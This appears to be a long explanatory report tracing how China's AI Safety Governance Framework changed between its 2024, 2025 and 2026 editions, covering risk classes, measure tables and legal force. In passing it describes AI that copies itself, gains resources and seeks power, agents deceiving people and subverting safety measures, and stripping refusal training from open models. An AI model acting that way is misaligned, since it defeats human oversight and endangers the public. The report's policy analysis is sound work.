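# How China's AI Safety Governance Framework changed from the 2024 and 2025 editions to version 3.0

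## What is the AI Safety Governance Framework, and does it bind anyone?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence, from faulty training data to systems that escape human control, and recommends what developers, companies, government bodies and ordinary users should do about them. A national standards committee known as TC260 publishes it in Chinese and English and has issued a new edition every September since 2024. The framework is not law, but China's main internet regulator guides the work on it, and TC260 has begun writing national standards to put parts of it into practice.

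TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during China's national cybersecurity week, a yearly awareness campaign. The 2025 launch took place at the week's main forum and the 2026 launch at the opening ceremony in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator behind the project. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC also writes binding rules, including those on generative AI.

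TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, is part of the Standardization Administration of China and drafts many of the country's technical standards for AI. It recently set up a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some translations still use its older English name, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee.

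### The logic the editions share

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a three-step method: classify the risks, address them with technical measures, then add "comprehensive governance", which includes laws, oversight, training and industry self-regulation. It says this core logic carries over from the earlier editions. The framework then gives safety guidelines for the people who build, run and use AI.

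The framework's treatment of personal data leaks shows how its parts fit together. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists leaks caused by improper data processing, unauthorised access, attacks and deceptive interactions among its risks. Under its technical measures, developers whose training data contains sensitive personal information should handle that data according to China's data protection standards and regulations. Its governance measures recommend better rules on personal information at each stage, from training and labelling to use and output. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), the guidelines for particular groups advise government departments and operators of critical infrastructure to limit access to data, and general users to pay more attention to protecting their personal information.

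The matching of risks to measures is looser than this example may suggest. Framework 1.0 lists six risks under "models and algorithms", including hallucination, theft of a model's parameters and adversarial attack (input crafted to mislead a model). It addresses all six with two technical measures: keep improving explainability, and develop models under secure standards that remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible. The framework therefore pairs groups of risks with groups of measures, and often gives no specific remedy for an individual risk.

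Framework 2.0 kept the first edition's overall structure and added detail to every part, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European readers. Framework 3.0 follows the same order: principles, risks, technical measures, governance measures and guidelines. Its appendices cover risk grading, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks by calling other software) and trustworthy AI.

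TC260 planned from the start to revise the framework. Version 1.0 says its measures need continuous updating because the forms and effects of AI risk change as the technology develops. The preface to version 3.0 attributes the latest revision to AI's move over the past year from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

### Three classes of risk

The current edition sorts risks into three classes, and TC260 derives them from three ways of looking at AI.

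Seen as information technology, AI has defects and weak points in its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, and these are *inherent* risks. For example, a chatbot may recommend a book that doesn't exist because of how its model produces text, even though no one has misused it.

*Application* risks concern AI as a tool, which people can use carelessly, maliciously or for the wrong purpose. A fraudster who clones a customer's voice to get past a bank's telephone check, for example, may be using a system that works exactly as designed.

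The third class comes from AI's effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and it extends to the possibility that AI slips out of human control. These are *derivative* risks. Pupils who let a chatbot write their essays for years, and never learn to write one, suffer harm of this kind even if every essay is accurate and no one has broken a rule. (The English contents page of 3.0 uses both "secondary" and "derivative" for this class. The Chinese term is the same in both places.)

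Framework 1.0 had only the first two classes, inherent risks and risks in applications, and 2.0 added the third. Several of the social effects were already in 1.0, under risks in applications. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to 1.0, but the official text has headings for only two.

The classes also overlap. Version 1.0 lists hallucination as an inherent risk and again among the application risks, where the concern is that AI in self-driving cars or medical diagnosis could endanger people. The classes mostly record where a risk begins, so one failure can appear in two classes as its consequences spread. When comparing editions, a heading that appears for the first time may therefore contain a risk that TC260 had earlier filed elsewhere.

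### One word for safety and security

Readers used to English-language debates may find the list oddly mixed, because "AI security" there usually means protecting systems against attackers, while "AI safety" means preventing harm from the systems themselves, including harm their makers didn't intend. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). On the cover of 3.0, it appears in the title, where the English has "Safety", and in the committee's name, where it forms part of "Cybersecurity".

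Translators have not settled on "safety" or "security". DataGuidance's *China* (2024) uses "safety" in its headline but "Security" in the title it gives the document. China Daily's report of the same week uses "artificial intelligence security". TC260's own English version of 1.0 uses both words in one heading, "Safety and security risks".

Because a single word covers the whole field, a cybersecurity committee can put very different dangers on one list without having to justify the combination. Framework 1.0 covers stolen model parameters, phishing emails, foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips, and propaganda by social media bots. The last entry on its long list is loss of control, in which AI acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Most of the list would be familiar to a corporate security department or a content regulator,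 so the first edition is not mainly about loss of control, although "AI safety" in its English title may suggest that.

The committee has also broadened what it wants to protect. The first principle in 1.0 includes a promise of timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The matching passage in 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development. On the day 3.0 came out, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings about AI escaping control from researchers at the American developer Anthropic had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

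### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The framework also has a diplomatic origin. In October 2023 Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of how countries should govern AI together. The Initiative stresses preventing risks and steadily improving AI's safety, reliability, controllability and fairness, according to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance from CAICT, a Chinese research academy. The opening paragraph of version 1.0 says the framework was written to implement the Initiative and to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others.

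The tie is most explicit in that first edition. The official announcement of 3.0, published in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions the Initiative only in connection with 1.0 and 2.0, and presents the new edition as a response to new trends in AI. The preface to 3.0 does not name the Initiative. Its principle on international cooperation refers instead to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China was still promoting as a proposal when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covered the 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

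How much weight to give the diplomatic side depends on the intended audience, because a text meant for foreign governments would reveal less about what Beijing plans to do at home. Sheehan and Singer conclude that 2.0 is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. The stated link to the Initiative, the official English translations and several passages on international cooperation suggest a foreign audience. But the CAC launched 2.0 at a domestic event, even though the United Nations General Assembly met the following week and China presented a different AI initiative there. The first edition had also already led to domestic standards. The launch of 3.0 in Jinan fits their conclusion, though after three September launches in a row it may partly be routine.

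### Legal force

No edition is mandatory. The CAC's notice on 2.0, which Geopolitechs translated, describes it as a "technical document" of TC260, and the committee described 1.0 as "technical guidance" when it released it. Geopolitechs compares the first edition to a toolbox and distinguishes it from hard law. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and attaches legal requirements to them. Framework 1.0 classified risks without ranking them, and the five grades that TC260 added in 2.0 are also guidance.

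Companies in China have binding duties on AI, but these come from laws and regulations rather than the framework. In 2024 DLA Piper described a regime in which the authorities had to assess and approve every AI system, and China has since added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Some of the framework's advice refers to such duties. For example, version 1.0 tells providers to follow the rules on cross-border data flows and export control. A company that ignores this advice may well face penalties for breaking those rules, but not for disregarding the framework.

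Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, thinks version 3.0 can put pressure on companies even though it is not compulsory. In an interview with the state broadcaster, published as CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies, and so saw reason for companies to meet it before regulators apply it. Wen also saw a commercial incentive, because users will put more trust in a company that follows the guidance voluntarily.

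This is a lawyer's expectation of how officials will behave, and it is reasonable, since officials who must judge whether a company took enough care need something to judge by. But the interview appeared two days after 3.0 was released, too early for any regulator to have a record of using it this way. Wen also says that regulators can use the yardstick, but doesn't suggest that they must.

Sheehan and Singer, writing about 2.0 in October 2025, also say that the framework does not bind anyone, but they think it could preview coming technical standards and possibly regulations. Their main evidence is what happened after each release. Four months after 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard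 for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding instruments much faster.

There is good evidence that the Framework previews standards, though many Chinese national standards are non-binding recommendations. The evidence that it previews regulation is weaker, and consists of the CAC's role, the influential experts and companies involved in the drafting, and version 2.0's call for sector regulators to adopt its grading system. Any rules the Framework previews may also not be stricter than existing ones. DLA Piper found a proposal in version 1.0 to require official approval only for AI systems above a certain capacity or in certain sectors, which would be lighter than the regime the firm described at the time.

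According to Geopolitechs, the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and has used the yearly framework to keep its influence in the meantime. Geopolitechs also describes version 1.0 as groundwork for more detailed rules. But if the CAC can steer companies through guidance that it updates every September, it has less reason to legislate soon.

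## How did the 2024 edition classify the risks of AI?

Framework 1.0 lists 26 risks, half inherent in the technology and half arising from its use. TC260 sorts the inherent risks by the part of the technology they come from: models and algorithms, data, or "AI systems", meaning here the software tools, computing facilities and supplies that a model depends on. It sorts the risks from use mostly by where the harm falls: cyberspace, the physical world and the economy, people's thinking, or ethics.

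*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, describes TC260 as organising risks by source rather than by the kind of harm. It was written after 2.0 came out, and its description fits only the inherent half of 1.0. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) describes 1.0 more accurately, referring to the "sources and forms" of risk. Mixing the two methods adds to the overlap between the classes. Bias or discrimination appears in six of the 26 entries, since it can enter through an algorithm's design, the training data or the labels on that data. It can then do harm through what a system writes or how it profiles people.

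Chinese researchers still use the basic split. For example, *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin, Chen Jiyun and colleagues, 2026) traces the risks of language models to complexity inside the model and interactions outside it.

### Thirteen risks inside the technology

The codes in the last column are TC260's own numbers for the technical measures it assigns to each risk.

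| Group | Risk | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | Explainability | Outputs that no one can predict or trace, which makes errors hard to correct and responsibility hard to assign | 4.1.1(a) |
| | Bias and discrimination | Prejudice from designers or from poor data | 4.1.1(b) |
| | Robustness | Weaker performance or wrong decisions under changing conditions or interference | 4.1.1(b) |
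| | Stealing and tampering | Theft or alteration of a model's parameters, structure or functions | 4.1.1(b) |
| | Unreliable output | Hallucination | 4.1.1(a), (b) |
| | Adversarial attack | Inputs crafted to mislead a model | 4.1.1(b) |
| Data | Illegal collection and use | Collection without consent; improper use of personal data | 4.1.2(a) |
| | Improper content and poisoning | Illegal, false or biased training data; sabotage of the data | 4.1.2(b) to (f) |
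| | Unregulated annotation | Incomplete guidelines, incapable annotators, labelling errors | 4.1.2(e) |
| | Data leakage | Exposure through mishandling, unauthorised access, attacks or deception | 4.1.2(c), (d) |
| AI systems | Defects and backdoors | Flaws or hidden entry points in development tools and interfaces | 4.1.3(a), (b) |
| | Computing infrastructure | Malicious consumption of computing power; threats that spread between facilities | 4.1.3(c) |
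| | Supply chain | Foreign restrictions that cut off chips, software and tools | 4.1.3(d) |

An adversarial attack changes only the input to an AI system, and attackers can even choose the result, as Rescorla notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). For example, a few stickers on a stop sign may cause a car's camera system to mistake it for a speed limit sign.

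Data poisoning happens earlier, before or during training. A language model learns from its training data how probable each next word is, and an attacker can shift those probabilities by planting false or altered examples. TC260 puts poisoning in the same entry as data that is illegal, biased or too uniform, although those faults need no attacker. The next entry covers annotation, which means labeling data, such as marking which photographs show a pedestrian. Careless annotation can do similar damage.

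"Stealing and tampering" includes inversion attacks, in which someone typically asks a model many questions and uses the answers to reconstruct its workings or its training data. Version 1.0 gives model theft and inversion their own entry, but Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, which compares the Chinese framework with American and international ones, treats them as kinds of adversarial attack. Backdoors appear in two entries of 1.0 because an attacker can hide one in the model or in the tools used to build it.

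The supply-chain entry is the furthest from ordinary usage. Security specialists often use the term for attacks that arrive through someone else's product. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the example of the 2025 Shai-Hulud attack, which compromised a handful of widely used software packages. Framework 1.0 instead describes "certain countries" that use export restrictions and other "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supplies. It names no country, but American limits on chip sales to China are the obvious case.

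In the Atlantic Council brief *Supply chain*, Brackett (2026) defines the AI supply chain as all the physical and virtual resources needed to develop and deploy models, which makes both a chip embargo and a corrupted software package supply-chain problems. TC260 describes only the embargo as a supply-chain risk, but it addresses both problems by advising companies to consider how secure their supplies are and to track and repair flaws in hardware and software.

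### Thirteen risks from its use

| Group | Risk | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace | Information and content safety | False, discriminatory or infringing output; threats to national and "ideological" security | 4.2.1(a) |
| | Confused users and bypassed authentication | Unlabelled AI content; fake faces and voices that pass identity checks | 4.2.1(a) |
| | Leakage through improper use | Staff entering internal data into AI services | 4.2.1(b) |
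| | Abuse for cyberattacks | Automated hacking, password cracking, malicious code, phishing | 4.2.1(a) |
| | Flaws passed on by model reuse | Security flaws in a base model that reach the models built on it | 4.2.1(a), (b) |
| Real world | Traditional economic and social security | Errors or breakdowns in finance, energy, transport or medicine | 4.2.2(b) |
| | Illegal and criminal activities | Teaching criminal techniques, hiding crimes, making tools for them | 4.2.2(a), (b) |
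| | Misuse of dual-use technology | Help for non-experts with weapons of mass destruction; cyber weapons | 4.2.2(a), (b) |
| Cognitive | "Information cocoons" | Personalised information that narrows what people see | 4.2.3(b) |
| | Cognitive warfare | Fake news, extremist content, foreign interference, social media bots | 4.2.3(a), (b), (c) |
| Ethical | Discrimination and the "intelligence divide" | Profiling that entrenches prejudice; a widening gap between regions | 4.2.4(a) |
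| | Challenge to the traditional social order | Upheaval in industry and in views on work, childbearing and education | 4.2.4(a), (b) |
| | Uncontrollable AI | AI that gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | 4.2.4(b) |

The entry on model reuse reflects how companies build AI products. Many start with a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that someone else has trained, and fine-tune it by training it further for their own purpose. A security flaw in the foundation model can then reach every product built on it. Sheehan and Singer credit 2.0 with the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, including flaws that spread in this way. 1.0 had already described how flaws spread but did not connect this with open models, and it recommended open-source release as one way to strengthen the supply chain.

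An "information cocoon" is close to what English speakers call a filter bubble, in which a service learns what people like and shows them more of it until they rarely see anything else. The entry in 1.0 also covers the data collection behind such services, which can reveal individual users' needs and habits and even what the public is thinking about. The recommended measure addresses this data collection through strict limits on profiling, but does not include making feeds more varied.

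Cognitive warfare means trying to change what people in another country believe or value, usually to weaken that country. In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (2025), an article on AI and international security, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong explain that generative AI makes propaganda quick to produce in large amounts and lets it evolve rapidly, which causes lasting pollution of the information people rely on. They expect this to deepen divisions between states and raise the risk of conflict. The definition in 1.0 is broad, covering fake videos, interference in other countries' internal affairs, and bots that gain the power to decide what people discuss online.

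The entry on the traditional social order is much vaguer. It warns that AI may transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" but does not mention unemployment. Sheehan and Singer call its reference to labour "brief and ambiguous".

### How the closing table matches risks with measures

Framework 1.0 ends with a table that lists every risk alongside technical and governance measures. The table draws on 21 technical measures and ten governance measures.

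The row for data poisoning and improper content is the fullest, with five technical measures. Developers should protect intellectual property, exclude sensitive data on weapons of mass destruction, follow the standards for personal and other important data, use truthful and diverse data from legitimate sources and filter out wrong or biased data, and obey the rules on cross-border data and exports. Only the advice on sources and filtering does much against poisoning, and filtering may miss the planted examples because a careful attacker will make them look correct. For all four data risks, the governance column recommends better regulation of data security and personal information.

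Seventeen of the 26 risks have only one technical measure, and many share it with the risks listed next to them. The framework lists one measure, protecting a running model against interference and tampering, for four of the five cyberspace risks. This measure addresses the hijacking of a model, but it does little to stop a criminal from using an intact model to write phishing emails, or to help a reader who can't tell that a picture is artificial.

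Clear labels would help that reader. Version 1.0 recommends them among its technical measures, but the table lists that measure under defects and backdoors. The governance column partly makes up for this by listing traceable AI services, including labels on their output, for all application risks.

The table's oddest match is for accidents in ordinary services, such as a self-driving car misjudging a junction. The only technical measure it lists for them is better tracing of how people end up using AI systems, "to prevent high-risk application scenarios" such as making weapons of mass destruction. Emergency controls for AI in key sectors would fit better, but the table lists them only against risks to social order and risks from uncontrollable AI. AnJie Broad Law Firm's *Facing AI, Employing A Safe Approach* (2024) reproduces the table with the same match, so this isn't an error in one copy.

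The governance column is even less specific, listing the same five measures for all thirteen application risks. A news feed that narrows a reader's interests is therefore subject to the same measures as a model that helps someone design a weapon. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* noted in 2024 that the technical measures largely lacked provisions for frontier risks, the dangers of the most capable models, even though the framework's list of risks includes several of them.

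The table works best as an index to the rest of the document. A company that used it as a checklist could fill in every row and still have no specific plan for an accident or a phishing campaign. AnJie Broad Law Firm advised companies to respect existing law, set up risk tracking, internal review and reporting, and train their people, but it did not base this advice on the table's rows. The table also leaves out the safety guidelines, some of which are more concrete. Under one guideline, users in key sectors should be ready to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

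### Content control, software flaws and AI agents

Among its cyberspace risks, the 2024 edition lists threats to "ideological security", the protection of the Communist Party's official ideology, at the same level as flaws in a reused model. Both entries cite the measure against tampering. A cybersecurity committee can treat the two alike if it regards a forbidden answer as a kind of system failure, because either a user's harmful prompt or a technical flaw can make a model produce something it should not.

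Chinese policy already covered this part of the list. According to Sheehan and Singer, China wrote its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. In China Daily in November 2025, a researcher named Wang described "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" as familiar safety topics.

Version 1.0 uses the phrase "ideological security" once, and its content entry has one technical measure. This does not show that the subject mattered little to the authorities, because companies already had content rules to follow. DLA Piper read the framework as encouraging companies to screen training data and output for material at odds with socialist ideology, and summarized this as advice to comply with those rules. Version 1.0 does not rank the risks, so the number and order of the entries do not show which ones TC260 considered most serious.

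Framework 1.0 has no category for AI agents or robots and never uses either term. It does cite self-driving cars as an example of AI that can endanger people, and one of its measures concerns platforms that bring several AI systems together. If an agent with access to a customer's email and bank account paid a false invoice, the case would fall under robustness, data leakage and perhaps adversarial attack, but no entry covers the decision to let software spend money without asking. Leone de Castris, by contrast, counts a system's autonomy as a source of risk in itself, along with physical capabilities such as control of a mechanical arm.

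The idea was already circulating in China. According to *AI Safety in China*, the state news agency Xinhua published an article in July 2024, two months before version 1.0, on the risk of agents deceiving people, subverting safety measures and escaping control. Two weeks after the framework came out, Alibaba Cloud and the research academy CAICT raised concerns about autonomous robots in a report.

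TC260 may have left agents out because few companies were using them yet. Galdon Clavell and colleagues find that the major AI regulations generally predate the use of agents, so the gap was not unique to China.

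## What did the 2025 edition add to the list, and what did it only move?

Framework 2.0 introduced the class of derivative risks. Press reports and analyses name eight. Three come from 1.0, where TC260 had classed them as "ethical risks", and five are new or grew out of a passing phrase. Outside this class, the main addition is a warning about open models, which anyone can download and alter.

The comparison below relies on journalists' and analysts' quotations from 2.0 and their summaries of it, not the full text, so the document may include risks that none of them mentions. They quote most from the derivative class of risks.

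The longest list for the other two classes comes from *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Lin names bias, robustness and adversarial attacks as technical risks, and poisoning and privacy leakage as data risks. The application risks are vulnerabilities, the misuse of critical infrastructure and malicious exploitation. All of these have close counterparts in 1.0. Lin's last group, "broader societal risks", contains disinformation, help with crime and possible weaponisation, which 1.0 treated as application risks. It also leaves out jobs and energy, so it isn't equivalent to the derivative class despite its name.

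### Harm without a fault or a culprit

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) opens its list of AI risks by attributing them to technical flaws and to the misuse, abuse or malicious use of AI. Yet the same list includes upheaval in industry and in people's views on work and family, which can happen without either. If an insurer replaces its claims handlers with an AI system that works accurately and is used lawfully, the handlers still lose their jobs.

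The third class is a separate category for such harms. SESEC describes it as covering the effects of large-scale adoption. Scale matters because a decision that is ordinary business for one insurer changes the value of work when it is made across a whole economy.

The passage on jobs in 2.0 describes an economy in which capital, technology and data matter more and labour matters less. It doesn't attribute this shift to misuse, although *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article that quotes 2.0 at length, introduces the passage as a warning about AI misuse.

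AI escaping human control fits poorly among the derivative risks. It would be a sudden failure of particular systems, whereas the others build up gradually as more people use AI. TC260 seems to have included it because its consequences would reach everyone.

### Eight derivative risks and their forerunners

| Derivative risk in 2.0 | Closest entry or phrase in 1.0's list of risks | Result |
|---|---|---|
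| Amplified discrimination and bias | Ethical risk: profiling that entrenches social prejudice | Moved |
| Challenge to the social order | Ethical risk, in almost the same words | Moved |
| AI escaping human control | Ethical risk: AI that gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | Moved and extended |
| Falling demand for labour | A mention of changing views on employment | New |
| Strain on electricity, land and water | None | New |
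| Weaker ability to learn, research and create | A mention of changing views on education | New |
| Ethics of research in biology and genetics | None | New |
| Emotional dependence on humanlike AI | None | New |

The entry on social order is the clearest example of a risk that the 2025 edition only moved. Both editions describe AI as changing the tools and relations of production, restructuring traditional industries and altering views on employment, childbearing and education. The English verb for the change in views is "transforming" in 1.0 and "upending" in Jiang's quotation from 2.0. This difference doesn't show that the Chinese text changed, because Jiang's English version of the sentence on labour also differs from Sheehan and Singer's.

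SESEC lists bias amplification among the ethical concerns in the new class. The matching entry in 1.0 also covered the "intelligence divide" between regions, but the published accounts of 2.0 don't mention whether the divide also moved. Lin's outline still includes bias among the technical risks, so bias still appears in more than one class.

TC260 kept the main elements of the passage on control, including an AI that becomes self-aware, and added that AI's intelligence might make a sudden, unexpected leap.

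The 2.0 entry on jobs amounts to a new risk because the 2024 text on the subject was so thin. The 2024 edition mentioned a change in "views on employment", which could mean only that young people want different careers. In 2.0, TC260 argues that AI shifts importance towards capital, technology and data, which lowers the value of labour and then markedly reduces demand for traditional labour. Sheehan and Singer call this "a marked upgrade". The quoted passages contain no estimate of how many jobs will go, or in which industries.

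The entry on resources is new in 2.0. The 2024 entry on computing infrastructure covered security threats, while this one covers the electricity, land and water used in the ordinary building and running of data centres. As Jiang quotes it, TC260 partly blames "disorderly construction" and links the problem to China's goal of low-carbon development. The complaint is therefore at least partly about poor planning, which officials can correct without slowing the spread of AI.

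TC260 also warns that people who rely on AI tools may lose some of their capacity for independent learning, research and creative work. The 2024 remark about education was instead about what people think of schooling. SESEC summarises the new risk as a threat to education and innovation.

Two further entries are narrower. One concerns scientific ethics in sensitive fields such as biology and genetics. Sheehan and Singer write that AI makes biological information more widely accessible. Biological weapons have their own entry, so this one is presumably about research that crosses ethical limits without any intent to kill.

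The other narrow entry is about chatbots and similar products that imitate human company. Users can become emotionally dependent on them, and this dependence then influences the users' behaviour. The closest risk in 1.0 was that people might not realise they were dealing with a machine. Labels can fix that, but they do little for someone who is attached to a companion they know is artificial.

Version 2.0 did introduce derivative risks as a class, as is commonly said, but three of the risks in it were already in 1.0. Jiang correctly writes that the category first appears in 2.0. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar whom CCTV News interviewed about 3.0, said that 2.0 added coverage of derivative risks, including those to employment and ethics, although "ethical risks" was already a heading in 1.0. Geopolitechs wrongly dates the class to 1.0 and also credits that edition with covering data centres'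 electricity use and students' loss of creativity, neither of which 1.0 lists.

TC260 kept the new class in 2026, though it is the shortest of the three and takes up about three of the nineteen pages on risks in the English version of 3.0.

### Why open models received more attention

Here, an open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and fine-tune it for a new purpose. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 warns in version 2.0 that the defects such a model passes on can also get worse in the process.

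Suppose an odd phrase makes an open model ignore its instructions. A bank fine-tunes the model to answer customers, and a software company fine-tunes it to sort job applications. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's earlier behaviour in place, so both products may inherit the weakness, and an attacker who discovers the phrase can try it on both. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can fix it once for all its customers. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but can't make the bank install it and may not know that the bank has a copy.

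Safeguards can disappear in a similar way. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for working malicious code. Someone who has the weights can undo much of that training by training the model further on examples in which it complies, and can then pass the altered copy to others. TC260 warns that open foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

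Only 2.0's warning about criminals who build models is new in substance. Version 1.0 already covered inherited flaws, and its entries on crime and cyberattacks were about people using a model.

TC260 recommends stronger assessment of how flaws spread from foundation models and open models, a limited remedy that Sheehan and Singer find "unsatisfying". It still addresses inherited flaws more directly than the measures in 1.0, which were to protect a running model against tampering and control its output of sensitive data. An assessment could help the bank because, unlike those measures, it might lead a company to examine a model before building on it. It would do nothing about a criminal who deliberately trains a malicious model, since that person wants the dangerous behaviour and has no reason to look for it. Geopolitechs also lists open-source and supply-chain security among the governance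 measures in 2.0, but doesn't describe what they require.

Sheehan and Singer still single out this part of 2.0 because they think it is politically significant that an official Chinese document acknowledged the potential for misuse at all. Chinese developers had released many open models over the previous year, and the government had generally supported them. This is a fair reading, since a government has little to gain from publicising the dangers of something its own companies do well. But acknowledging a risk is a much smaller step than imposing a restriction, and the recommendation Sheehan and Singer quote would not stop anyone from releasing a model.

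### Other changes to the older classes

Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in 2.0, compared with 26 in 1.0. If TC260 had kept every old entry and added the five new derivative risks, the total would be 31, not counting any separate entry for malicious models. TC260 therefore probably merged or removed a few older entries, unless some of the new concerns share an entry. The published accounts don't list any that disappeared.

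TC260 may also have moved some software and hardware flaws from inherent risks to application risks. Version 1.0 listed weaknesses in development tools and interfaces, and the security of computing facilities, as inherent risks. Lin places "vulnerabilities" among the application risks of 2.0, and Geopolitechs gives flaws in chips or software as an example of an application risk. Geopolitechs presents this as a description of 1.0, but 1.0 doesn't classify such flaws that way, and the rest of the Geopolitechs description matches 2.0 much better. The two summaries suggest that the 2025 edition limited inherent risks to those in models, algorithms and data, but they are too brief to confirm it.

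The 2025 edition gave some existing risks more specific names. The 2024 entry on misuse of "dual-use" technology became one on losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Jiang lists it among the real-world threats, the same group as in 2024. Geopolitechs mentions the spread of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. Version 1.0 didn't use that word but had already described synthetic faces and voices that fool identity checks.

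The 2025 edition still had no separate category for agents and robots. Version 3.0 lists them separately, which CCTV News treats as one of its most obvious changes. Wen dates the rise of agents to the end of 2025, a few months after the 2025 edition came out.

### Why TC260 revised the list after one year

The preface to 2.0, as Jiang reports it, attributes the revision to technical progress that was "beyond expectation". Its two examples are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and so can handle harder tasks, and the release of small, efficient open models, which made it much easier for organisations to run AI themselves. The preface adds that the forms and scale of the risks, and people's understanding of them, were changing quickly.

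The CAC's release notice, in Geopolitechs' translation, is less specific. It says that AI technologies and applications had advanced rapidly and that the drafters had tracked how the risks were developing. In its own commentary, Geopolitechs adds two developments that the notice doesn't mention: large models were turning into agents, and brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine, were getting closer.

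The official reasons explain some changes better than others. The spread of small open models directly explains the warning about inherited flaws and malicious models, and reasoning models make a sudden leap in intelligence easier to imagine. But neither development accounts for most of the derivative class, since lonely people already used chatbots before 2025 and critics had long complained about AI's electricity use. The remark about changing understanding fits those entries better.

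Government policy offers another explanation. Sheehan and Singer point out that 2.0 appeared while the Communist Party was promoting its AI+ Plan, which aims to use AI to upgrade China's economy, society and government. They think 2.0 reflects some of the party's fears about the plan, including its effects on work and education. A state promoting such wide use of AI has good reason to consider these effects, even if every system works as intended.

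### How experts judged the new list

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In Wang's view, the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. According to Jiang, Wang also said that the new section went beyond established safety topics to cover social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival.

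The 2024 text supports only part of this. Scientific activity was a new subject, but version 1.0 already had entries on social structures and the danger to humanity. Wang's claim about the document's aim is better supported, because TC260 added a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on trustworthy AI.

Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also emphasised the extreme risks. In a Chinese explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong wrote that 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations, and gave AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples. Both were already in the 2024 list, but 2.0 made them more prominent. Hong may have been referring to that change, since a risk near the bottom of a long list can easily have no influence on policy.

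Hong also argued that 2.0 brought China closer to international practice. In Jiang's account, the evidence is the emphasis on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its source, which Hong compared with American and European approaches to synthetic media. Jiang adds that 2.0 recommends deepfake detection when governments publish information and when courts collect evidence. These examples support Hong's claim as it applies to labelling, but they give little evidence of whether China and other countries agree on the social risks in the new class.

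Neither Wang nor Hong is a detached critic. Wang's commentary appeared on the website of the CAC, which guided the drafting, so praise was expected, and which parts Wang chose to praise is more informative. Sheehan and Singer similarly treat Hong's explainer as a sign of how influential scholars interpret the document, but warn that it is an imperfect guide to future regulation. Their assessment overlaps with Hong's on catastrophic risk but gives as much space to open models and jobs. The remarks by Wang and Hong that Jiang reports don't discuss open models, although Jiang's newspaper article may have left that part out.

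Sheehan and Singer are also more cautious about what a longer list will change. They expect control of politically sensitive content to remain the priority in China's binding rules, and they think Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice. They see the attention to open models, weapons and loss of control as an attempt to consider large dangers before they arise.

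## How does version 3.0 rearrange the risks inside the technology itself?

Framework 3.0 lists 17 inherent risks, four more than TC260's first edition, the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). Twelve continue entries from 2024, although TC260 has split or merged several. The other five, which had no separate entry among the inherent risks in 2024, are unreliable safety mechanisms, models that depart from expected behaviour, training data from unclear sources, false information about individuals, and flawed synthetic data.

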